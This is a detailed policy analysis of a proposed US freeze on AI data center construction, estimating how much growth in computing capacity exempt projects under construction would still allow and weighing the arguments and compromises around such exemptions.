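No company can use all of the country's AI computing capacity for one model. Colossus 2 has about 8% of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and competing companies own or rent the rest. A freeze would limit the largest training runs to the capacity of the largest exempt site if each run had to fit on one site. If a run could use several sites, the limit would be closer to one company's total capacity.

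Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026, Google's four campuses in or near Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had a combined 510,000 H100-equivalents. Google's largest single campus, in Oklahoma, had about 310,000.

Training across nearby buildings is already routine. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. Each building processes part of the training data, and the buildings combine their results at every step. Only 11.3% of the network traffic crosses between buildings. Meta's next models may need millions of chips, and power limits are forcing it to spread those chips across regions that can be more than 200 km apart.

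There is less evidence for training over such distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run coordinated across many sites, and Lockwood, who collects public statements on the subject, notes that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart, but with a model of only 340 billion parameters. In June 2026 Epoch AI still described training across several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier. Epoch may not count GPT-4.5 because the distance between its clusters is unclear.

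Microsoft is linking sites over longer distances. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the link between its Fairwater sites lets it divide different kinds of AI work among them, and describes them as "a network of sites supporting that one job." OpenAI reports training frontier models at both Abilene and Fairwater, but that doesn't show that any single run has used both.

Epoch AI has worked out what it would take to split a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of fiber. Each site would work on its share of the data for about five seconds, then exchange results with the others in under a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take only five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

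Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. Long-distance links can fail, and software that runs across several sites is harder to manage. Li and colleagues found that better settings could make training across buildings up to 65% faster than Meta's production setup, so a poorly tuned run could waste much of the capacity gained by linking buildings. A freeze would give companies a stronger reason to solve these problems, because linking sites could be the only way to make a training run larger.

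Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, is easier to split between data centers. One data center can update the model while another runs copies of it to generate attempts. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement. At first, every chip generating attempts waited 7.8 seconds for each new version of the model. With a better transfer system, the first copy waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds.

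Training works less well across sites with looser connections. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model across three supercomputers that combined their results only occasionally. Its prediction error score was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at one site. This is weak evidence about large companies with dedicated fiber, but it suggests that scattered small data centers would be a poor substitute for a large campus.

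### Better algorithms

Companies can also build more capable models without using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3 each year, with a range of 2–6×. At 3× a year, a company whose compute stayed constant through two years of a freeze could still train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute with the old methods.

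But algorithmic progress might slow under a freeze, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. If the supply of chips were fixed, a company that used more of its chips for one large run would have fewer left for finding better algorithms.

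## How many years of growth could the exempt projects supply?

If a freeze began now and exempted everything under construction, the exempt projects could keep US AI capacity doubling every year for about a year and a half. New capacity would first fall short of current plans in late 2027, and the gap would widen quickly in 2028. A freeze with no exemptions, like the federal bill, would leave no exempt projects to supply further growth.

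These estimates come from two methods. One compares planned openings with buildings developers have already started. The other compares exempt capacity with capacity now running.

### When would new capacity fall short of plans?

SemiAnalysis expects about 34 GW to open in its top 20 states in 2027, of which developers have started 25 GW, and 62 GW nationwide in 2028. Barkin and colleagues do not say exactly how much of the 2028 capacity has begun, but Thomas's count of construction nationwide allows an estimate:

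- 57 GW under construction in early November 2026
- minus about 3 GW that should open by the end of 2026
- minus 25 GW due in 2027
- leaves about 29 GW due in 2028 or later

The next table shows what would happen if a freeze began at the end of 2026 and exempted all of this construction. It starts from 59 GW of US data centers of every kind, which is Goldman Sachs's estimate for the end of 2027 minus the additions it expects during 2027. It assumes all 29 GW opens in 2028, so the real shortfall that year could be larger.

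| Year | Planned additions | Already started | Shortfall | Year-end total without a freeze | Year-end total with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 34 GW | 25 GW | 9 GW | 93 GW | 84 GW |
| 2028 | 62 GW | Up to 29 GW | At least 33 GW | 155 GW | Up to 113 GW |

The freeze would leave the country with about 10% less capacity at the end of 2027 than it would otherwise have, and 27% less a year later. If openings were spread evenly over 2027 and the buildings already under construction opened first, the shortfall would begin around October. It would be very unlikely to begin before August, because even Colossus 2 took eight months to open.

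How much capacity a freeze would prevent depends on whether SemiAnalysis is right about how much would open without one. The 57 GW under construction and the roughly 50 GW now running add up to about 107 GW, or 90% of BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030. If that forecast is right, a freeze lasting until 2030 would reduce capacity by only about 11 GW, because a lack of power would have stopped most of the other projects anyway. SemiAnalysis expects far more to open because it thinks developers will bypass the grid by generating their own power.

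### How long could growth continue at its recent pace?

The second method asks how long the exempt projects could sustain a given rate of growth. If running capacity grows by the same factor every year, the exempt projects are used up when growth since the freeze equals their total capacity:

**running GW × (yearly growth factor)^years = running GW + exempt GW**

Solving for the number of years gives:

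**headroom in years = ln(1 + exempt GW ÷ running GW) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 56.7 GW is exempt and 30 GW of AI data centers are already running:

- 1 + 56.7 ÷ 30 = 2.89, so total capacity could grow to 2.89 times its current level
- if capacity doubles every year: ln(2.89) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 1.5 years
- if capacity grows 1.5× a year: ln(2.89) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 2.6 years

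The 30 GW is a round number for illustration. Nobody publishes a complete count of running US AI capacity, but Epoch AI's data can be scaled up. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in early 2025. Together, these figures give:

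- 20.4 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 44 GW worldwide
- 44 GW × 75% ≈ 33 GW in the United States

This estimate is rough because both percentages measure computing capacity, which doesn't translate exactly into power, and the US share is more than a year old. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its coverage is 30% to 79%, which puts the US figure between 19 and 51 GW.

Estimating from chip sales gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6× a year and chip efficiency 1.4×, so power should be growing about 1.9× a year. If chips enter use three months after they are sold, about 46 GW would now be running worldwide, and 75% of that is 35 GW.

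With 33 GW running, the 57 GW under construction would supply 1.4 years of growth if capacity doubled each year, or 2.5 years if it grew 1.5× a year. Doubling is close to the recent trend and to SemiAnalysis's forecast. If all the capacity SemiAnalysis expects is for AI, the US total would grow from 33 GW to 67 GW in 2027 and 129 GW in 2028.

The two methods give different dates because the formula treats the exempt projects as a single stock that can open whenever growth requires it. On that basis, the headroom lasts until mid-2028. But a building due in late 2028 cannot fill a gap in 2027, so the schedule method shows a shortfall sooner, though a small one at first.

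Computing power would grow more than electrical power. If the 57 GW held Blackwell chips like those at Abilene, total US AI compute would rise to about 2.7 times its present level. With the later chips projected for Shackelford County, the multiple would be about 4.8. Both figures assume that today's 33 GW is as well equipped as Abilene, but much of it has older chips, so the true multiples would be higher.

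### Four possible exemptions

The table applies both methods to four possible cut-offs. The last column assumes that 2027's openings are spread evenly over the year.

| What the freeze exempts | Exempt capacity | Headroom if capacity doubles yearly | Headroom at 1.5× a year | First shortfall against SemiAnalysis's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | None | At once |
| Buildings past the shell stage | 16–24 GW | 0.6–0.8 years | 1.0–1.3 years | Summer 2027 |
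| Everything under construction | 57 GW | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | About October 2027 |
| Everything permitted | 106 GW | 2.1 years | 3.5 years | Early 2029 |

The second row uses the range for nearly complete projects, which may include some buildings without finished roofs. This capacity could all open within a short period. If every building were fitted out within the 150 days Epoch AI assumes, the last one would open in May 2027. Total capacity would then be ahead of the pace of doubling every year, but it would fall behind by late summer because nothing else could open.

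The last row is the most optimistic. Its 106 GW is slightly more than the 96 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 and 2028 combined, but it includes projects that have permits without a tenant or power supply. An exemption for permitted projects might therefore delay the first shortfall by much less than the table suggests.

If capacity doubles every year, exempting permitted projects as well as started ones adds at most 0.7 years of growth, even though it nearly doubles the exempt capacity, because each year of doubling requires twice as much new capacity as the year before.

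### Which assumption matters most?

Apart from the cut-off, which lawmakers choose, the growth rate has the largest effect on the answer. The table starts from 1.4 years of growth, the estimate for a freeze that exempts everything under construction, and varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in power without a freeze | 2.3× to 1.5× a year | 1.2–2.5 years |
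| Running US AI capacity | 51 GW to 19 GW | 1.1–2.0 years |
| Share of exempt capacity that is for AI | 50% to 100% | 0.9–1.4 years |
| Whether the 57 GW is facility or IT power | Facility to IT | 1.4–1.7 years |
| Exempt capacity that developers never finish | 20% to none | 1.2–1.4 years |

BloombergNEF's forecast implies much slower growth, about 20% a year for all US data centers. At that rate, headroom would be longer still, because the 57 GW would cover almost four years of growth. Headroom can be long because the exempt projects would add a lot of computing, or simply because capacity would have grown slowly even without a freeze.

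The AI share matters because trackers count all data centers, including those that store files or run websites. BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of total US capacity. The share is probably higher in new buildings than in old ones. Epoch AI's chip figures imply that AI used about 20 GW of additional US power in 2026. That is almost all of the 21 GW of data centers that *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecast would open that year. But Goldman Sachs counts only 13.6 GW opening, so either the chip-based estimate is too high or Goldman's count is too low.

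A freeze that covered only AI data centers would also let developers finish the non-AI buildings. Some owners might then move ordinary computing into those buildings to make room for AI in older ones, though many older buildings could not cool the newest chips.

### What if the freeze starts later?

A later freeze would exempt more capacity because developers would keep starting new buildings.

The 57 GW now under construction equals about 16 months of SemiAnalysis's planned openings. If developers keep building this far ahead, the capacity under construction at any later date should equal the capacity due to open in the following 16 months. The estimate below uses 73 GW for 2029, halfway between the 62 GW expected in 2028 and the 84 GW that Ontiveros and colleagues expect in 2030. It also assumes that all new capacity is for AI and opens on schedule.

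| Freeze begins | AI capacity running | Exempt construction | Total once exempt projects open | Headroom at a yearly doubling | Headroom runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 33 GW | 57 GW | 90 GW | 1.4 years | Mid-2028 |
| July 2027 | 50 GW | 71 GW | 121 GW | 1.3 years | Autumn 2028 |
| January 2028 | 67 GW | 89 GW | 156 GW | 1.2 years | Spring 2029 |

Delaying the freeze until 2028 would add 66 GW, or more than 70%, to the total capacity the country could reach. At Abilene's 370,000 chips per gigawatt, that is enough for about 24 million more chips. But the exempt projects would supply slightly fewer years of growth, because running capacity would grow faster than the exempt stock. Each year of delay would therefore postpone the end of rapid growth by a little less than a year.

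The exempt stock may not keep growing this fast. Thomas's US figure for November is slightly below Bernstein's North American figure for April, and Wood Mackenzie found that developers were announcing fewer new projects. If the stock were still 57 GW in January 2028, headroom from that date would be only 0.9 years. A rush to qualify before the freeze would enlarge the stock, especially if laying foundations were enough.

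### What could hold up exempt projects?

Exempt projects still need power, chips and money. Goldman Sachs's on-time rates of 50–60% include projects that have not started, so buildings already under construction should be on time more often.

Late projects are still exempt, so delays would spread the same exempt capacity over a longer period and slow growth from the start. If only 60% of the 25 GW due from started projects in 2027 opened that year, AI capacity would grow from 33 GW to 48 GW, or about 1.5×, and more exempt capacity would remain for 2028 and 2029.

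The grid may not be able to supply the exempt projects on schedule. Its record for new data centers is about 10 GW in a year, and another 10 GW could open with their own power plants in 2027. The total of 20 GW is less than the 25 GW that has already started and is due that year. At 20 GW a year, the 57 GW under construction would take almost three years to open.

In that case a freeze would have little effect on total capacity before late 2029. Developers would be waiting for electricity with or without a freeze, and the exempt buildings could use whatever power became available. The freeze could still hurt companies whose unstarted sites had power while their competitors' exempt sites did not.

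Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US grid to run out of spare generating capacity by 2027. They report that delivery times for gas turbines and the large transformers used in power plants have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. A utility may promise a data center 500 MW for 2027 and then push the date back to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

Developers have partly worked around these shortages with smaller engines and fuel cells. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. That would be more than enough for the 57 GW under construction if all of it went there, but some may be spare generators or equipment for projects that have not started. Only about 3 GW of data centers with on-site power are due to be running by the end of the year, so developers have yet to install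 most of the equipment.

**Chips.** Filling 57 GW would take about 21 million chips like those at Abilene. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that memory chips and logic chips, which do the calculations, could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. However, BloombergNEF's scenario based on forecast chip sales has enough chips for 207 GW of new US capacity between 2023 and 2033, which is 63 GW more than the company thinks developers can build and power.

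If chips run short, some exempt buildings will stand partly empty, and a freeze will reduce compute by less because chip supply would have limited growth anyway. A freeze could also ease shortages for exempt projects. Developers of frozen sites might sell their places in the queue for transformers and turbines, and construction crews would be free to work elsewhere.

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the 57 GW would cost about $1.7 trillion. About $1.1 trillion of this is for servers and networking equipment, and companies probably have not paid most of that yet. An exempt project could therefore fail because its owner cannot afford the equipment.

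The largest cloud companies have less cash to spare. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Any further growth would then depend more on borrowing or savings. But Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Morgan Stanley also expected the large cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans after AI shares fell in November, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

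A freeze could make lenders more or less willing to fund exempt projects. Finished data centers would become scarcer, so their owners could charge higher rents and repay loans more easily. But a lender might still refuse to fund a project whose exemption was in dispute, or a campus whose later phases were frozen. Such refusals would favor companies that can pay for their own buildings.

Power is the most serious of these risks for 2027 because planned openings far exceed past grid connections. Chips and money could matter more in 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects nearly twice as much capacity to open.

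### The largest single site

Headroom is shorter for the largest single site, which matters for training runs that companies cannot easily split. Colossus 2 holds the record with 1,246 MW of IT power. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW by mid-2028. The record for IT power has grown 2.3× a year, so:

- ln(2,263 ÷ 1,246) ÷ ln(2.3) ≈ 0.7 years

The exempt projects could supply about 0.9 years of growth in the record for compute at a single data center. That record has grown 3.3× a year, and Fairwater Wisconsin should reach about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.475 million at Colossus 2 today.

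Single sites could stay near the trend for the next year. In June, Epoch AI expected a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. That is below the trend's projection of 4.6 million for that month, but within its range of uncertainty. By late 2028, a site would need about 16 million to match the trend, far more than any site on Epoch AI's list.

That list leaves out sites where construction has not started, so without a freeze a new campus could still fill the gap. Candidates include Meta's planned 5 GW expansion of Hyperion and SpaceX's new buildings in Southaven. A freeze would stop any parts of such campuses that missed the cut-off, so it could limit growth at the largest site sooner than it limited growth in the national total.

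How the exemption treats phased campuses makes a large difference. If the last nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin lacked foundations when the freeze began and the exemption covered each building separately, the site would stop at 737 MW. Colossus 2, at about 1,531 MW from February 2027, would then hold the record for IT power until more of Hyperion or another campus already started opened.

The record for compute could still rise. All ten buildings at Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County are under way, and the campus should reach 4.2 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. It would have less IT power than Colossus 2 but more than twice as much compute, because its chips would be newer. Companies could also get around the limit on single sites by training one model across several sites.

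### What happens when headroom runs out?

After headroom ran out, total compute could still grow about 1.4× a year if the freeze let owners replace chips, because chips become more efficient at that rate. If new buildings were allowed, power would also double each year, and compute would grow about 2.8× a year. The country would therefore have about half the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and about a quarter after two.

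Replacing chips that quickly would be expensive, but owners could probably afford it. If a freeze held US AI capacity at 90 GW, owners would spend about $450 billion each year replacing a quarter of their servers and networking equipment. By comparison, Arnold put the 2026 capital spending of the 14 largest listed data-center operators at close to $750 billion, including buildings and spending abroad. If the freeze also banned chip upgrades, compute would stay roughly flat once the last exempt project opened.

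The leading AI developers could keep increasing their compute for longer than the country as a whole by taking a larger share of US chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to frontier AI. If these developers use less than half of US capacity, they could at least double their use without any new buildings. That would add about a year of growth if their use doubles every year. They would have to outbid other users, and cloud companies might prefer to keep the chips for their own products.

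Even a freeze that ended before headroom ran out would leave a gap in openings later. Suppose it lasted through 2027 and exempted everything under construction. Data centers would keep opening during the freeze, but developers couldn't start new ones. The gap would come mostly in 2028 and 2029, because data centers that would have been started in 2027 would open up to a year late. Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build and a very large one, costing $10–30 billion with its power plant, takes two to three.

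Developers could shorten this gap by securing land, permits and equipment during the freeze if it stopped only construction. If the freeze also stopped permits, the approval process would add to the delay.

### Published estimates of a freeze's effect

Analysts have estimated how much capacity the 2026 pauses could delay, but they measure it in gigawatts rather than years of growth, and mostly for individual states. The estimates differ widely because some count every project in a place that might freeze construction, while others count only projects likely to fall behind schedule.

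| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware (SemiAnalysis) | 2.3 GW | Projects that local freezes have delayed |
| EconoTimes (Morgan Stanley) | About 5 GW | US capacity that could slip to 2029 |
| Barkin and colleagues | 5.7–30 GW | 2028 capacity in states that might elect a governor who favors a pause |
| Thomas (Cleanview) | 158.6 GW | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs or has imposed a pause |

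Barkin and colleagues estimated this range just before the November elections. The low figure assumed that the less restrictive candidate would win in each state, and the high figure assumed that every candidate who wanted a pause would win. They treat even the 30 GW as capacity at risk, because how much is delayed will depend on which permits each project still needs and how long the pauses last.

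The highest estimate came after the vote, when the analytics firm Orennia put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). This is more than three times the capacity under construction nationwide, so most of it must be in projects that have not started. Many of those would never have been built, and others would not have opened until the 2030s.

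Morgan Stanley's 5 GW is the most useful figure for comparison because it is an estimate of an actual delay. It equals about one month of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028. For a national freeze that exempts everything under construction, the schedule method gives a shortfall of at least 33 GW that year, more than six times as much. A national freeze would apply in every state, while state pauses may end within months.

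## Should a freeze exempt projects already under way?

Exempting projects already under way does little to weaken a freeze meant to protect towns from new demands on their water, land and power. The exemption weakens a freeze much more if the goal is to slow frontier AI, because over half of the capacity due to open in 2027 and 2028 is in buildings that developers have already started.

Few people in the debate have addressed exemptions directly. The federal bill would stop unfinished projects. The U.S. Senate text cites Hyperion among its reasons for acting, stating that Mark Zuckerberg "is building" a data center the size of Manhattan in Louisiana. But the sponsors' summary describes a ban on new projects. In June, more than 520 organizations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of "new hyperscale data centers", according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States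 Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* also calls for a pause on new data centers. Neither request specifies what should happen to a half-finished one.

### Arguments for an exemption

The most common argument for an exemption is fairness to people who spent money because officials had let them build. While Charlotte was drafting its freeze, Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said the freeze would exempt any project whose full set of construction plans had already been submitted (Montes Lara, 2026, *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*).

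Contractors also rely on these projects. Mike Elmendorf, who heads a contractors' association in New York, told Construction Dive that its members had turned down other work to prepare for data centers. The projects he described still lacked permits, so exempting only permitted projects would not help those firms. An exemption broad enough to cover everyone who had prepared to build would include a large share of planned projects. It might also be fair to compensate developers for their losses without letting them finish.

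Exempting projects already under way would also preserve construction jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that a boilermakers' union in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years and is now assembling a class of over 200. The project in Jay, Maine, was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs, according to Construction Owners' *Maine Data Center Moratorium Debate Offers Key Lessons for Construction Industry* (2026).

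Still, an exemption probably would not persuade building-trades unions to support a freeze, because their members need another project when the current one ends. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building-trades council, says in Plautz (2026), *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Maine's unions withdrew their support for the state's bill once lawmakers added a freeze, even though the freeze would have left existing permits in place. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its members nationwide to oppose freezes.

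Other unions disagree. About half a dozen leaders of unions in the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, joined Sanders in April to call for a freeze, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The AAUP, which represents university faculty, supports the federal bill and rejects what it calls a "false choice" between union jobs and democratic oversight. Its members do not build data centers, so they would lose less from a freeze than construction workers would.

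Exempting started projects would also reduce the compensation the government might owe, since the developers with the strongest claims would be exempt. Developers would still sue over who qualified, as Eco TIP West did in Chatham County.

Finally, an exemption can make a freeze easier to pass. Maine's governor would have signed the state's bill if it had exempted the project in Jay. Oklahoma City adopted a freeze in April, and a few weeks later its council voted 7–2 to exempt existing data centers with loads of 75 MW or less, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma City offers data center exemptions* (2026).

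An exemption would probably not be enough to get a freeze through Congress. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties reject a freeze. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". An exemption would partly address his concern, because US capacity would keep growing for a year or more, but opponents could still object to the freeze's effects after that.

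### Arguments against an exemption

For people worried about advanced AI, the main problem with an exemption is that the most powerful campuses are already under construction. Exempting the buildings already started would let the six campuses compared earlier increase their running IT power by about 80%. Stargate Frontier, also unfinished, should have almost three times the compute of any site running today. A freeze that exempted these projects might barely affect the largest training runs in its first year.

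Some safety advocates doubt that even a stricter freeze would achieve much. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that companies would keep using existing data centers and put more money into research, so a one-year freeze might delay frontier AI by only months. The essay does not model this delay, but exempting unfinished buildings would shorten it.

Supporters of an exemption can reply that the exempt projects would eventually run out, so a freeze of three or four years would still slow AI. That would do little to reassure people who expect dangerous systems within two years, but those who expect them in the 2030s have more reason to accept an exemption if it helps a long freeze become law.

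An exemption would also weaken the pressure on AI companies to accept regulation. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents a freeze as leverage to win democratic control of AI. A company with a year of exempt construction could wait before making concessions. It might want the freeze to continue, since its competitors could not start new sites.

That advantage for early starters is another objection to exemptions, but a freeze without exemptions would favor the companies that finished first. SpaceXAI could keep running Colossus 2, while Meta would have nothing running at Hyperion. An exemption would let Meta catch up, but it would not help a company whose campus was still only planned.

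Exemptions can also reward developers who rush. In *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*, Krieg (2026) reports that climate activists in Seattle were still trying in October to delay a project that had gotten in before the city's freeze. A cut-off date set in the past would remove most of that reward.

Stopping half-built sites could also push computing abroad. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge notes that Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction in the region continued. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If the United States stopped unfinished projects, companies could send the servers meant for those sites overseas. To prevent this, the federal bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.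 Because it would also bar upgrades at home, owners might be unable to install those servers in the United States or sell them in most other countries.

### Why supporters of a freeze want different things

Local opponents usually want to stop a particular proposal. In September 2025, more than 100 people spoke against a billion-dollar data center in Howell Township, Michigan, and almost two-thirds mentioned water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The township adopted a six-month freeze that November, and the developer later withdrew. Whether half-built data centers in other states were exempt made no difference to Howell.

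In much of New York, local campaigners would lose very little if a freeze exempted projects already under construction. In May, large projects seeking grid connections in the state by 2030 totaled 12.7 GW, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. Only one was under construction. In *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*, the environmental group Alliance for Green Economy welcomed the governor's order for protecting "some communities" and asked for the legislature's broader bill.

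People who live beside a construction site have more reason to oppose an exemption, because they would get the noise, pollution and water use that a freeze was supposed to prevent. Memphis chose a short pause over a one-year freeze, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026), but neither option would remove the Colossus 2 campus, which is already running.

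Concern about electricity bills can be a reason to stop a project or to let it finish. Stopping a campus before construction begins avoids the cost of new power plants and lines, but stopping a half-built one may come too late because the utility has already spent money on its connection. If Meta could not finish Hyperion, for example, Entergy's other customers might have to cover some of the cost of the campus's gas plants, depending on Entergy's contract with Meta. Utilities therefore have a financial reason to want started projects finished.

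Safety advocates care more about the largest campuses than about the number of new proposals. Their demands often do not mention buildings. In March, about 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco whose organizers wanted AI companies to pause development if their competitors did too. Many in the safety movement also think fears about data centers' water use are exaggerated. The technology writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating" to some people on the labor left.

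The groups overlap, though. PauseAI wants to halt the most advanced AI development, and one of its campaigners estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI (comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*).

Sanders has tried to unite local opponents of data centers with AI safety advocates. In his office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he treated Denver's local freeze as support for a national one. Purser counters that Denver acted because of land use and electricity, not fear of advanced AI. Most local groups could accept an exemption for projects already under way and still stop the next proposal, but safety advocates would lose much of what they wanted from the first two years of a freeze.

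### Compromises

Lawmakers could allow some construction to continue while limiting how much computing it adds. If US AI capacity would otherwise double every year, a freeze that exempted everything under construction would leave room for about 1.4 years of growth at that rate. The table shows estimates of how six compromises would change that figure.

| Compromise | National headroom | Main enforcement problem |
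|---|---|---|
| Exempt buildings must open by the end of 2027 | 0.6–0.9 years | Deciding who gets an extension |
| No site may exceed 1 GW of IT power | Just under 1.4 years | Measuring on-site power and spotting linked sites |
| Developers accept reporting or safety conditions | 1.4 years if they comply | Judging compliance and punishing violations |
| The government buys out unfinished parts of seven large campuses | About 1.35 years | Agreeing on a price |
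| Companies may finish buildings, but training runs have a size limit | 1.4 years, but not for larger runs | Detecting large runs |
| Companies may finish buildings, but chip installation has a quota | Set by the quota | Tracking chips |

**A completion deadline.** About 28 GW of the capacity now under construction should open by the end of 2027. If only 60% of next year's share opened on time, the total would be about 18 GW. These two totals give the range of 0.6–0.9 years.

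Officials could easily check whether most data centers had opened by the deadline, but they would face pressure to grant extensions whenever a utility was late. A developer that realized in mid-2027 that it would miss the deadline might abandon the site. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC*, which reports the views of a trade association for engineering firms, lists clear timelines among the ways a freeze can avoid such abandonment.

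**A 1 GW cap on each site's power** would hardly change the national total, because most data centers are far smaller. But at the six campuses compared earlier, the IT power that started buildings have yet to add would fall from about 3.1 GW to 1.7 GW, assuming Colossus 2, which is already above the cap, could keep its current power but not expand. The largest site's power would stop growing immediately, though its compute could still increase with better chips.

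Companies would respond by building more sites just below the limit and linking them. John Crossley, a lawyer at K&L Gates, said in a Construction Dive interview republished by Construction Owners that a fixed threshold creates "odd incentives", since a developer that needs more power in its second year can't simply expand. Officials could count nearby sites together, as Montgomery County, Maryland, does by applying its 25 MW threshold to a "group of facilities", according to S&P Global. Distant sites linked by fiber would be harder to regulate, so a limit would work best against training runs that need a single campus.

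An exemption could depend on how a developer runs the finished site. New York legislators have proposed a related bill that would require large data centers, potentially including existing ones, to each get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*.

Building-trades unions are more open to conditions on construction than to a halt. Sean McGarvey, president of their national federation, praised the labor standards in a federal data-center bill as "common-sense" (NABTU, 2026).

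To enforce AI safety conditions on exempt projects, regulators would need more information than the Sanders bill requires. The bill calls for quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, energy, water, noise and jobs, but not on its chips or training runs. An exemption could require reports on those too, along with inspections and safety tests before a company released a new model.

Requiring companies to pass tests in exchange for an exemption would slow AI only if they failed the tests or had to wait for them. It would still give the government information for setting stricter limits later. Officials would have the most leverage before a building opened, because withholding permission to switch it on is easier than shutting it down once customers depend on it.

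**A buyout.** The government could pay developers to leave buildings unfinished. The six campuses and Stargate Frontier have about 4.5 GW of IT power started but not running, assuming nothing at Stargate Frontier is running yet. Using Epoch AI's cost estimate:

- 4.5 GW × $12 billion ≈ $54 billion for the land, buildings and utility works
- if developers have spent half of that ≈ $27 billion

This excludes servers, which companies could use elsewhere. Owners would probably ask for more than they had spent, especially if a freeze made finished data centers scarce. Buying these buildings would reduce national headroom by only about 0.1 years, because they make up about a tenth of the capacity under construction. But it would remove several of the sites most useful for very large training runs.

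Officials could easily see from satellite images whether work had stopped, but they would have to deny payment for foundations that developers poured only to qualify for it. They would also need to stop companies from using the payments to build elsewhere.

**Limits on training runs.** Lawmakers could regulate AI development directly instead of trying to slow it by freezing construction. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules. Companies could still finish data centers for other uses, so exemptions for construction would matter much less.

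A forbidden training run would be hard to detect in time. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, about twice the compute used for Grok 4, Colossus 2 could reach it in roughly two weeks. An older Brookings essay, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, argues that the government lacks the staff and technology to verify compliance nationwide. That is less of an obstacle for the largest runs, because relatively few sites can support them. Inspectors would still need access to the companies' computing records, because satellite images don't show whether a data center is training a model or serving users. Lawmakers would also have to lower the limit as better algorithms let companies do more with the same compute.

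A quota on chip installations could cover both new buildings and replacements in old ones, which would close a gap left by most construction freezes. A quota of zero would stop growth in installed computing power, while a larger one could allow a chosen rate of growth. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments have leverage because AI depends on large amounts of compute from a narrow supply chain. Officials could require manufacturers to report deliveries and then check the chips at each site, though smuggled or relabeled hardware would be a problem.

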